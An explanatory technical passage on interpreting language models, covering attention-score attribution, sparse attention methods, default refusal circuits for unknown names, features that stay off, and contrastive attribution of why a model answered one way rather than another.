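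To test this, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They needed fewer than half as many heads for this effect when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They attribute this to later heads, which normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, a head that looks unimportant in a graph may be a backup for an earlier one.

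In the multiple-choice example, a bias on the query side gives the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. This tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" features on the text of option B and, in further runs, raising them on option A or C. The model's answer changed, which they present as confirmation of the mechanism.

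This explains how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to receive input from features for the end of the war, both on "1945" and in the question. Error nodes hide how information moves between those tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the answer further.

They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes", and whether a banana is red, and it answered "No". Two groups of heads compare the colour word with "banana" directly. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. The same "banana" features can therefore lead to either answer, depending on which heads carry the information. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour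 in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

A graph with frozen attention would be especially misleading here, because it would show "banana" features contributing to the answer for both prompts. The features involved differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" feature in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required stronger steering than the reverse. This might mean that the model accepts a statement only if several checks succeed, but rejects it after one clear mismatch.

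The same heads behaved similarly when the model had to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They responded to the difference of five between 18 and 23, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. Evidence from the weights supports this account without relying on features. The eigenvalues of W, which indicate whether a head tends to give similar vectors high or low scores, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because they have not established which other properties these heads can check.

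The steering results make these accounts more convincing than the graph alone would, but every prompt in the case studies is only a few short lines long. Published graphs also often still omit attention. For example, Hanna and Ameisen froze attention patterns, as in the original method, in their 2026 study of planning.

### Attention as a competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but the amount of information a head moves depends on its attention weight, which also depends on the scores at every other position. The head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax:

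attention(i) = e^score(i) / Σⱼ e^score(j)

Suppose one position has a score of 5, as in the earlier example, and every other position has a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the position with the score of 5 gets 148 / (148 + 19), or about 89%, of the attention in a prompt with 20 positions. In a prompt with 10,000 positions, it gets 148 / (148 + 9,999), or about 1.5%.

| Positions | Attention to a score of 5 | Score needed for 89% |
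|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 11.3 |

The feature pairs behind the score of 5 could be identical in all three rows. To focus on one passage in a long document, a head needs a much higher score there or much lower scores elsewhere. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 11.3 against zeros has the same effect as a score of 5 against −6.3 at every other position. In the second case, most of the explanation is whatever lowered the other 9,999 scores, which doesn't appear in the list for the chosen position. The list can also overstate a term's importance, since a term that adds 3 to the score at every position would rank near the top without affecting the attention pattern.

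A short prompt can have the same problem. If "1945" and "1865" both had a score of 5 among 20 positions, each would get 47% of the attention. If a mismatch with the question then lowered the score of "1865" to 0, "1945" would return to 89%, although its own score had not changed. To explain why the model attended to "1945", a researcher would also have to explain why "1865" scored low.

QK attribution can be calculated for every position, including the negative terms, so the necessary information is available. Kamath and colleagues found some of these inhibitory effects by hand. For example, "red" and "banana" together lower the concordance heads' score. But they have no automatic way to pick out the important effects, and a long prompt has thousands of positions to check. Inactive features pose a similar problem, since there too the explanation may lie in something that did not happen.

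Earlier work had the same problem. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire, but its tracing method follows only positive terms. The method also considers only heads that put at least half their attention on one token. The head in the example above would meet that threshold with 20 positions but not with 1,000.

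### Simplifying attention

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give each pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed. They train an existing model to keep as few gates open as possible without raising its prediction error above a set target. Whenever the error is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases.

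The sparse version of GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention links, or fewer than ten links per head in a 64-token passage. The sparse version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. Prediction error rose only slightly in both. On a task that required copying a letter sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

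Attribution graphs also became simpler. When GPT-2 completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "large", the "large" features influenced "small" mostly through five heads in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Calculating which heads were responsible for a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

However, the sparse model differs from the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, only about 40% to 50% were the same. The overlap between individual attention links was 5% to 10%, not far above the 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They consider this an expected result of reorganising the computation, but it makes a graph of the sparse model weak evidence about the original. A developer who wanted the benefit would therefore have to deploy the sparse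 version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. Fine-tuning took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on a single H100 processor.

Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 64-token passages and OLMo-7B on 512-token passages. They made attribution graphs only for GPT-2, because a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would have required too many resources. In a preliminary test at 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B found hidden facts about as accurately as a dense one (91.9% against 91.8% on one task and 92.2% against 92.5% on another), but they did not trace how the sparse model found them. If each head kept the reported 0.4% of its links, it would still have more than 100,000 at that length. Draye and colleagues describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

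*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a substitute for its attention layers, much as a transcoder substitutes for an MLP. The method, Lorsa, replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 smaller ones, of which 128 are active on each token. Each small head writes in only one direction, which makes its role easier to identify. In the sum 36 + 62, for instance, three small heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43 and the other two to ranges of final digits, and together they single out 36.

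Lorsa is meant to address attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share one job. About a quarter of the small heads that He and colleagues found do work that the original model spreads across several heads. In such cases, QK attribution for any one of the original heads could mislead. Lorsa has weaknesses too. Many of its parameters never become active, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a better starting point for training sharply reduces their number. It was also trained on short texts, of 256 tokens for the small Pythia-160M model and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B.

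The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed Lorsa and has since combined it with transcoders in what the team calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate attribution graphs with this approach for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes next to the usual features, and selecting a unit shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

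In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) simplify an existing model's attention patterns on longer texts without any training. They calculate that a single attention pattern takes up 20 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, so storing the patterns of every head would require terabytes. Their algorithm divides the text into blocks, often of 32 tokens, and repeatedly discards the blocks that matter least to each part of the text. It keeps as few blocks as it can while the model still produces the same next two tokens.

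They tested this on written reasoning and on finding a "needle", a fact hidden in irrelevant text, with up to 20,000 tokens. The algorithm removed 97% to 99% of attention links in the reasoning texts and 90% to 96% in the needle task. At 1,000 tokens, they compared a pattern just dense enough for the model to find the needle with one that was too sparse. The comparison revealed two routes from the needle to the output.

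These maps show where information may have travelled, but Rosser and colleagues traced only attention, not the MLP layers. The maps contain no features, so they don't explain why a head attended to a particular block. Matching two tokens is also a weak test of whether the simplified model still works like the original. Different heads stood out at different text lengths, which Rosser and colleagues say needs more research.

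| | Model | Longest text | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | Attribution graphs and the heads behind their edges |
| | OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | The heads and links a task requires |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 tokens | Accuracy only |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 tokens | Small substitute heads |
| Rosser and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 20,000 tokens | Attention between blocks of text |

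Engineers who make attention sparse to save computing time already work with much longer texts. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) compares such methods at 16,000 to 128,000 tokens on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it measures the models' performance, not how easy they are to understand.

One of these efficiency methods might also help with interpretation. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, representing each query and key as a vector with only a few non-zero entries. If each vector has at most 16 non-zero entries, the attention score is a sum of at most 16 terms, compared with the 10,000 feature pairs in the earlier estimate. Researchers would still have to find out whether the individual entries mean anything.

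## A name the model does not know: explaining an answer by features that stayed off

A model sometimes gives an answer only because the features for a different response stayed at zero, much as an attention head can focus on one position because something lowered the scores of the others. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to say in one word which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

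The refusal depends on the chat format, in which a human's messages alternate with replies from a character called the Assistant. Without this format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A guess is reasonable there because the name of a sport usually follows such words in ordinary text. Developers fine-tune models to avoid guessing when replying as the Assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents guessing.

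### Declining by default

The attribution graph is for the first token of the apology. In it, features related to sports promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active where the Assistant challenges the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are generally active in chats with the Assistant. They also receive input from "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these "unknown name" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the "can't answer" features are on by default in any chat, and the "unknown name" features whenever a name appears. They call such arrangements default circuits.

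For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which override the default by inhibiting the "can't answer" features. Every "can't answer" feature is weaker than on the Batkin prompt or completely off. With the apology suppressed, "Basketball" gets support from the Jordan features and from a more general path from the word "sport" to names of sports.

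Related work on another model makes this account more plausible. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes the paper's interventions on Gemma 2 2B as limited to English. The post's own search, which used transcoders and included Arabic prompts, found shared entity features spread over layers 4 to 10.

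### What steering confirmed

If known-entity features control whether the model answers, raising them should make it answer questions about people it does not know. Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

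Other tests fitted the account less well. Raising the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. The researchers did not establish why, but the "known answer" features may still have inhibited the "can't answer" features directly. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal values. They take this as a sign that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

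The circuit also helps explain a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers running the experiment, the model declined to answer.

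In the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When Lindsey and colleagues raised them, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model invented a paper. Stronger steering had a larger effect. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially strengthened the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and eventually the model refused.

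"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" proposes that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. The steering results support this, but they cover a single hallucination in a single model. The paper also leaves open whether the circuit reflects real knowledge of what the model can answer or only a guess based on how familiar a name is. The Karpathy case fits a guess based on familiarity better.

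### Why the graph misses the suppression

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +1.2 and +0.4 from default inputs and −2.0 from a known-entity feature. The total is −0.4, so the feature stays off if its threshold is zero. Without the known-entity feature, the total would be 1.6, and the "can't answer" feature would turn on and promote an apology.

None of this appears in an ordinary attribution graph of the answer. The "can't answer" feature is inactive, so it isn't a node, and the software doesn't draw the −2.0 edge because its target node is missing. The feature also has no effect on later nodes, because its value is zero. If its connection to the "Basketball" logit had a strength of −0.5, the feature would have lowered that logit by 0.8 when it was on. Suppressing the feature prevented that reduction, but the graph has no edge that shows this.

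The known-entity feature is active, so it starts out as a node. But if it only suppresses the refusal, it has no path to the output, so its influence score is zero and pruning removes it. If it also promotes "Basketball" directly, it stays in the graph, but the graph shows only that part of its role.

An attribution graph can miss complete suppression but still show partial suppression. If the known-entity feature contributed −1.0 instead of −2.0, the "can't answer" feature would have the value 0.6, and the unpruned graph would include that feature and the negative edge into it.

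The completeness score does not reflect the gap, because a feature with the value zero contributes nothing to the inputs that the score measures. So the graph could have a perfect score and still omit the reason the model answered at all.

The graph of the Batkin apology shows the default inputs, but these are also present in the Jordan prompt, so they can't explain why the model declined in one case and answered in the other. The difference is the −2.0 contribution that is missing for Batkin. A standard attribution doesn't show this absence because it reveals inhibition only by concepts present in the input, as *What is Missing?* (2026) points out for image classifiers.

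### Adding a suspected feature by hand

The missing edges are not difficult to calculate, because the input to an inactive feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, as it is for an active one. A researcher can run a backward pass from the "can't answer" feature and obtain the +1.2, the +0.4 and the −2.0. Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the "can't answer" features when they traced the Jordan prompt.

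The drawback is that someone has to know which feature to add. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. At the earlier illustrative speed of a hundredth of a second per pass, running a backward pass from every inactive feature at a single position would take about three and a half days.

The results would also be hard to use. A feature for Portuguese recipes is off in the Jordan prompt too, because nothing in the prompt concerns them. To find the features that matter, a researcher has to know which ones would have been on under slightly different circumstances. Ameisen and colleagues call these "counterfactually active".

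### Contrastive pairs

The Batkin prompt supplied those different circumstances. Researchers compare a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in one respect, and look at the features that are active in at least one of them. An average of 235 features are active per token, so a pair gives at most about 470 candidates at a given position. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be key to many future analyses.

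The candidates depend on which two prompts are compared, however. If the researchers had compared Jordan with a famous footballer, they would have found features for basketball and football. The "can't answer" features would presumably have been off in both prompts, so the comparison would have missed them. Comparing Jordan with Batkin reveals these features, but also others that differ between the prompts, such as those for celebrities and for the two surnames. The researchers still need steering to find out which of these affect the answer.

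Comparing a pair of prompts also requires a hypothesis, though a less specific one than adding a feature by hand does. The researcher doesn't have to know that a "can't answer" feature exists but does have to suspect that the familiarity of the name matters. If the instruction to answer in one word also helped suppress the refusal, comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts would not reveal it, because both contain the instruction. The researcher would need another pair, one prompt with the instruction and one without.

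This becomes laborious with long prompts. In a 10,000-token document, any of several hundred statements might have suppressed a refusal or a warning. Testing them separately would require several hundred edited documents, and some edits would change more than the researcher intended, for instance by making a later passage contradict an earlier one.

### Features one ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that would not require a second prompt. Researchers would ablate active features and look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the known-entity feature raises the total input to the "can't answer" feature from −0.4 to 1.6, which turns the feature on.

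A basic version of the search would run the model once for each active feature. At the speeds assumed earlier, it would take about as long as computing the full graph, which is 20 seconds for the 20-token prompt and 58 days for the 10,000-token one.

The search would find some irrelevant features. A feature with a total input of −0.1 turns on if the search removes any input below −0.1, even if the feature is unrelated to the answer. Researchers would therefore also need to test how much each newly active feature changes the output.

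The search can also miss the kind of feature it is meant to find. For example, two known-entity features might each contribute −2.0 to the same "can't answer" feature.

| | One suppressor | Two suppressors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −0.4 (off) | −2.4 (off) |
| One suppressor removed | 1.6 (on) | −0.4 (off) |
| Both removed | | 1.6 (on) |

If either of two suppressors is enough to keep the feature off, removing only one leaves it off. The search would then find neither suppressor, even though together they are the reason the model did not apologise. More redundancy makes the suppression both more reliable and harder to detect.

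The real circuit probably has this redundancy. Lindsey and colleagues found groups of "known answer" and "known entity" features that inhibit the refusal, and they steered them in groups.

Removing features in pairs would solve the example but take much longer. The short prompt's 2,000 active features form about 2 million pairs, which would take five and a half hours to test, and about 1.3 billion groups of three, which would take five months. No one appears to have published a test of the one-ablation search, so it is unclear how often suppression in real models depends on a single feature.

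*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses the general form of this problem. In what it calls an OR gate, any one of several inputs is enough to produce an effect. The two suppressors form an OR gate because either can keep the refusal off. Noising starts from a normal run and disrupts components, while denoising starts from a disrupted run and restores them. The paper proves that denoising can recover a complete OR gate and that noising cannot.

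In the example, denoising would start with both suppressors missing and the "can't answer" feature at 1.6. Restoring either suppressor lowers the total to −0.4, so the effect of each is visible separately. But denoising requires a run without any of the suppressors. A contrastive prompt such as the one about Batkin can provide one, though using it brings back the problem of choosing a pair.

Denoising also has a weakness, because it cannot recover a complete AND gate, in which an effect requires several inputs together. If suppressing the refusal required both a familiar name and a familiar topic, restoring only one would not suppress it. The paper therefore treats the two kinds of intervention as complementary.

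### Why weights that ignore the prompt do not solve it

A transcoder also has connections between features, called virtual weights, that don't depend on the prompt. To calculate one, Ameisen and colleagues add up what the earlier feature writes to the layers before the later one and take the dot product with the later feature's encoder vector. The result is the same whether or not either feature is active, so a strong negative weight from a known-entity feature to a "can't answer" feature should be visible even if the two are never on together.

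Many virtual weights are spurious. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even pairs that never occur in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features were uninterpretable or had no clear relation to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that they studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid this problem.

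One way to filter out interference is to check how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues score the connection from a source feature i to a target feature j as

score = V · average(aᵢ aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

where V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' values, and the averages cover a large set of texts. With this score, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. Lindsey and colleagues used the same score to trace a general "harmful request" feature back to features for particular kinds of harm.

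These were connections in which one feature activates another. The score fails for suppression. Suppose the known-entity feature has a value of 4 for every familiar name and a virtual weight of −0.5 to the "can't answer" feature, which together give the −2.0 in the example. The "can't answer" feature is off for every familiar name, and the known-entity feature is off for every unfamiliar one. The product of their values is therefore zero on every text, so the score is zero whatever the weight. A default input with a constant value of 3 and a weight of 0.4 gets a score of 1.2.

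Suppose 10 names out of 100 are only half familiar. For these, the known-entity feature is 2, which lowers the "can't answer" feature from 1.6 to 0.6. If the other 90 names are evenly split between familiar and unfamiliar, the score is about −0.08. A suppressor that sometimes fails to turn the feature off completely therefore ranks above one that always succeeds, but still far below the default input.

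Two features may never be active together because they are unrelated or because one always suppresses the other. The filter cannot distinguish these cases because they look the same in the data. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their score handles inhibition poorly, as attribution does in general, and that filters based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory weights.

They also describe another filter, which keeps only features active within a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, they kept features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Two features can pass this filter without being active on the same problem. Applied to questions about both famous and invented people, it could therefore keep a known-entity feature, a "can't answer" feature and the negative weight between them.

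But someone would have to include invented people in the set, so the method again depends on choosing the right contrast. Virtual weights also leave out effects that pass through attention. In the Jordan prompt, the name comes several tokens before the answer, so at least some of the information about it must reach the answer position through attention.

### Suppression spread over many features

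*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how widely a model can distribute suppression. The researchers studied Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the settings they used most, it reported one for about 39% of injections. It never reported one when they had injected nothing.

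The model answers "No" by default here, much as it apologizes by default when asked about an unfamiliar name. The researchers identified "gate" features that promote "No". These are typically most active when no concept is injected, and injecting one weakens them. When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the weakened values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore strongly affect the answer but do not fully determine it.

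Hundreds of thousands of features, called evidence carriers, weaken the gates, and different concepts activate different carriers. Removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Removing all of them roughly doubled the value of the most important gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. No small group of carriers was necessary or sufficient for detection.

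This gate was weakened but still active, so an attribution graph could include it. But if an inactive feature had this many suppressors, removing them one, two or three at a time would be unlikely to turn it on, so the two-suppressor example may understate the problem.

The study also comes close to automating the search for suppressed features. Its "steering attribution" divides the total effect of the injection's strength into contributions from individual features. In the graph for "bread", food-related features and more general ones lead through evidence carriers to the same dominant gate that the researchers had found by ablation.

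This agreement is encouraging, but the method requires comparing runs with and without an injection. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the injection and could vary its strength continuously. A user's question about Michael Jordan involves no injection, so researchers would first have to decide what to vary.

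## A refusal that did not come: comparing the output with its alternative

Suppose a language model complies with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, and a researcher wants to know why it did not refuse. An attribution graph starts from something the model wrote, so the researcher cannot trace a refusal that the model did not write. The question is also incomplete, because a model that begins its reply with "Sure" also did not answer in Portuguese or ask what the user meant, and each of these omissions could have its own explanation.

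To get an answer, the researcher has to name an alternative. It can be another output on the same prompt, such as "I apologize" instead of "Sure", or another prompt, such as a similar request that the model refused. The comparison of Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin in the last section used two prompts.

Yin and Neubig (2022) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. A contrastive explanation explains why a model predicted one token, the target, instead of another, the foil, while a counterfactual explanation describes how to change the input to make the model more likely to predict the foil. They warn that counterfactual methods may become intractable when the input is long and there are many possible foils.

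### What a counterfactual claim requires

Research on causality uses the word "counterfactual" more narrowly. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question to interpretability, using refusal as their example.

| Question | Applied to refusal | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Does the activity at some layer predict refusals? | The layer carries information about refusal |
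| Interventional | Does replacing that activity change how often the model refuses? | Intervening there affects refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal on this run |

Evidence for a claim in one row does not justify a claim in the next. A counterfactual query starts from a prompt x₀, the model's internal activity h₀ on that prompt, and the output y₀, which here is compliance. The goal is to find a replacement value for h₀ that would have made the model refuse x₀.

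Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a claim about one prompt is easier to check than one about a hospital patient, because researchers can run the model again on identical text with one activation changed. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport. This showed them what the change does on that prompt, but the result may not hold for others.

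A researcher can also find a change that makes the model refuse the harmful request without learning why its own safeguards failed to produce a refusal. For example, adding a strong enough push towards "I apologize" would make the model refuse, but the same push would probably make it refuse a request for a soup recipe too.

### Explaining the difference between two logits

An attribution graph explains a single number, and that number does not have to be the logit of the token the model wrote. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for instance, keeps the usual construction but traces the score of a linear probe, which measures how strongly the residual stream at one token points in the direction of some concept. To compare a refusal with compliance, a researcher can trace the difference between their logits:

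difference = logit(refusal) − logit(compliance) = h · (u(refusal) − u(compliance))

Here h is the model's final vector at the position before the answer, and each u is the output vector of a candidate token. Jacovi and colleagues (2021) use the same subtraction for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They point out that it gives a single direction, and that the model favours the first option exactly when h has a positive component along that direction.

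Existing software can do this calculation by starting its backward pass from the combined direction instead of from one token's output vector. The package page of the circuit-tracer library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a demonstration of such custom targets.

Ordinary graphs already contain a weak contrast. In the graphs Hanna and Ameisen built with this library, the target for a token is its output vector minus the average output vector of the whole vocabulary. A graph for "Sure" therefore shows why "Sure" scored higher than the average token, but almost none of the tokens in that average were plausible replies.

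The researcher still has to choose a token to represent refusal. Lindsey and colleagues use "I", because its developers trained Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize". But "I" can also begin a helpful reply, so part of what raises its logit may be unrelated to refusal.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three active features contribute directly to the two logits, and a fourth feature, which responds to harmful requests, is off.

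| Feature | Refusal logit | Compliance logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Assistant's reply | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Dangerous topic | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Request for instructions | +0.5 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmful request (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 |

The model complies because the compliance logit is higher by 1, which makes compliance about 2.7 times as probable as refusal. In an ordinary graph of the compliance logit, the feature for the start of a reply would tie for the largest contribution, at 3.0 out of 6.5. But it raises both logits equally, so it cancels out of their difference and doesn't affect the choice between complying and refusing.

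In the ordinary graph, the "dangerous topic" feature slightly supports compliance (+0.5). The contrast shows that it favours refusal, and that the request for instructions outweighed it.

Shared features drop out this neatly only when they act directly on the output. If a feature's effects cancel only through the later features it activates, pruning by absolute values still ranks it as influential.

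### Why the inactive feature still contributes nothing

Two rows of the table have a difference of zero, for different reasons. The feature for the start of a reply was on but its effects cancelled, whereas the "harmful request" feature was off. Suppose the "harmful request" feature has connections of strength +1.5 to the refusal logit and −0.5 to the compliance logit, and would have had the value 2 if the request had activated it. It would then have added 4 to the total difference, changing it from −1 to +3, and the model would very likely have refused.

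That a feature stayed off may well be the most important fact about the example, but the graph does not show it even with a contrastive target. Changing the target changes how the graph weighs the active features, but an inactive feature still contributes 0 × 2.0 = 0.

The connection strength of 2.0 is available even though the feature is off, so a researcher could narrow down the millions of candidates by listing the inactive features that would have pushed hardest towards refusal. However, direct connections to the output hardly depend on the prompt, so the list would be much the same for a request for a soup recipe as for a dangerous request. It would show which features can produce a refusal, but not which of them should have been active here or what kept them off.

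A contrastive target is most useful when the features for refusal were active but were outweighed by stronger ones. If they never became active, the researcher still needs a second prompt or a suspected feature to add by hand. Researchers can also compare the graphs for successive output tokens within a single reply. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to explain a refusal that came late, although the graphs did not show why the refusal circuit had stayed off until then.

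### How far contrastive targets have helped with real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive targets on failures of small Qwen3 models in four standard benchmarks. They traced the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a right one. Each node in their graphs is the model's whole vector at one token and layer, rather than a transcoder feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit difference among these nodes, working back one layer at a time.

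Coarser nodes make longer prompts feasible to analyze. The cases from GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens. But a coarser node shows only where something influenced the answer, not what concept was involved.

Suitable pairs of wrong and right tokens were hard to find. The wrong token had to be the first one at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked those on which at least two models agreed. The right token had to lead the model to a correct answer when the researchers substituted it for the wrong one. The researchers also required a logit difference above 1.

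| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

About a fifth of the failures had a usable pair. Tan and colleagues chose strict criteria to get clean cases, so the other failures may still be explainable. But many mistakes don't happen at a single token, and the researchers leave errors that build up over several steps to future work.

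In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the influence of each input token was enough to show what had gone wrong, without a graph. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a version with 4 billion parameters, but it had no such effect in the smallest model.

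This failure is explained by something missing, much like a refusal that did not come. The researchers knew which word should matter and had a larger model for comparison, so they could see that the instruction had no effect. Giving relevant tokens too little weight was the most common pattern in all four benchmarks. The scores don't show why the small model gave the word so little weight.

The graph helped in some cases where the input scores did not. One model should have produced an opening angle bracket but wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. The bracket had strong support and overtook "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in later layers. The equivalent for a refusal would be a model in which the refusal was ahead midway through the layers but fell behind near the end.

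Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model wrote a 0 instead of a 1 after working out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons.

People judged by hand whether each case counted as explained, though two of the researchers checked the findings independently. A separate test gives firmer support. On average, masking about two of the most influential input tokens was enough to stop the model from favoring the wrong token.

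None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these success rates may not carry over to refusals. The rule about rescuing the answer would still be useful there. A researcher who picks "I" as the refusal token can start the reply with it and check whether the model goes on to refuse. If the reply becomes "I'd be happy to help", contrasting the original output with "I" doesn't explain why the model didn't refuse.

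For some questions, researchers can check a contrastive explanation against a known answer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does this with grammar. If a model has to choose between "himself" and "herself", the explanation should rank the word that the pronoun refers to near the top. Researchers have no known answer to check against when they ask why a model complied with a request.

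### Units that are active because something is missing

A feature can also be active because another feature is inactive. Suppose an "unknown name" feature receives +2 from any name and −3 from an active known-entity feature. For Michael Batkin the known-entity feature is off, so the "unknown name" feature is on with a total of 2. An attribution assigns all of that 2 to the presence of a name and none to the name being unfamiliar.

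*What is Missing?*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, calls this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input, with everything else unchanged, lowers the neuron's activation:

activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without the concept)

To produce this, a network needs both a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or a constant bias, that keeps the neuron on when the concept is missing.

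Ordinary attribution divides credit only among things that are present, so the remedy is to explain the same neuron on an input that contains the missing concept. For Michael Jordan, the "unknown name" feature would have a total of −1, and the −3 from the known-entity feature would be visible. Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution, because in image classification it means explaining the score for one class on pictures of other classes.

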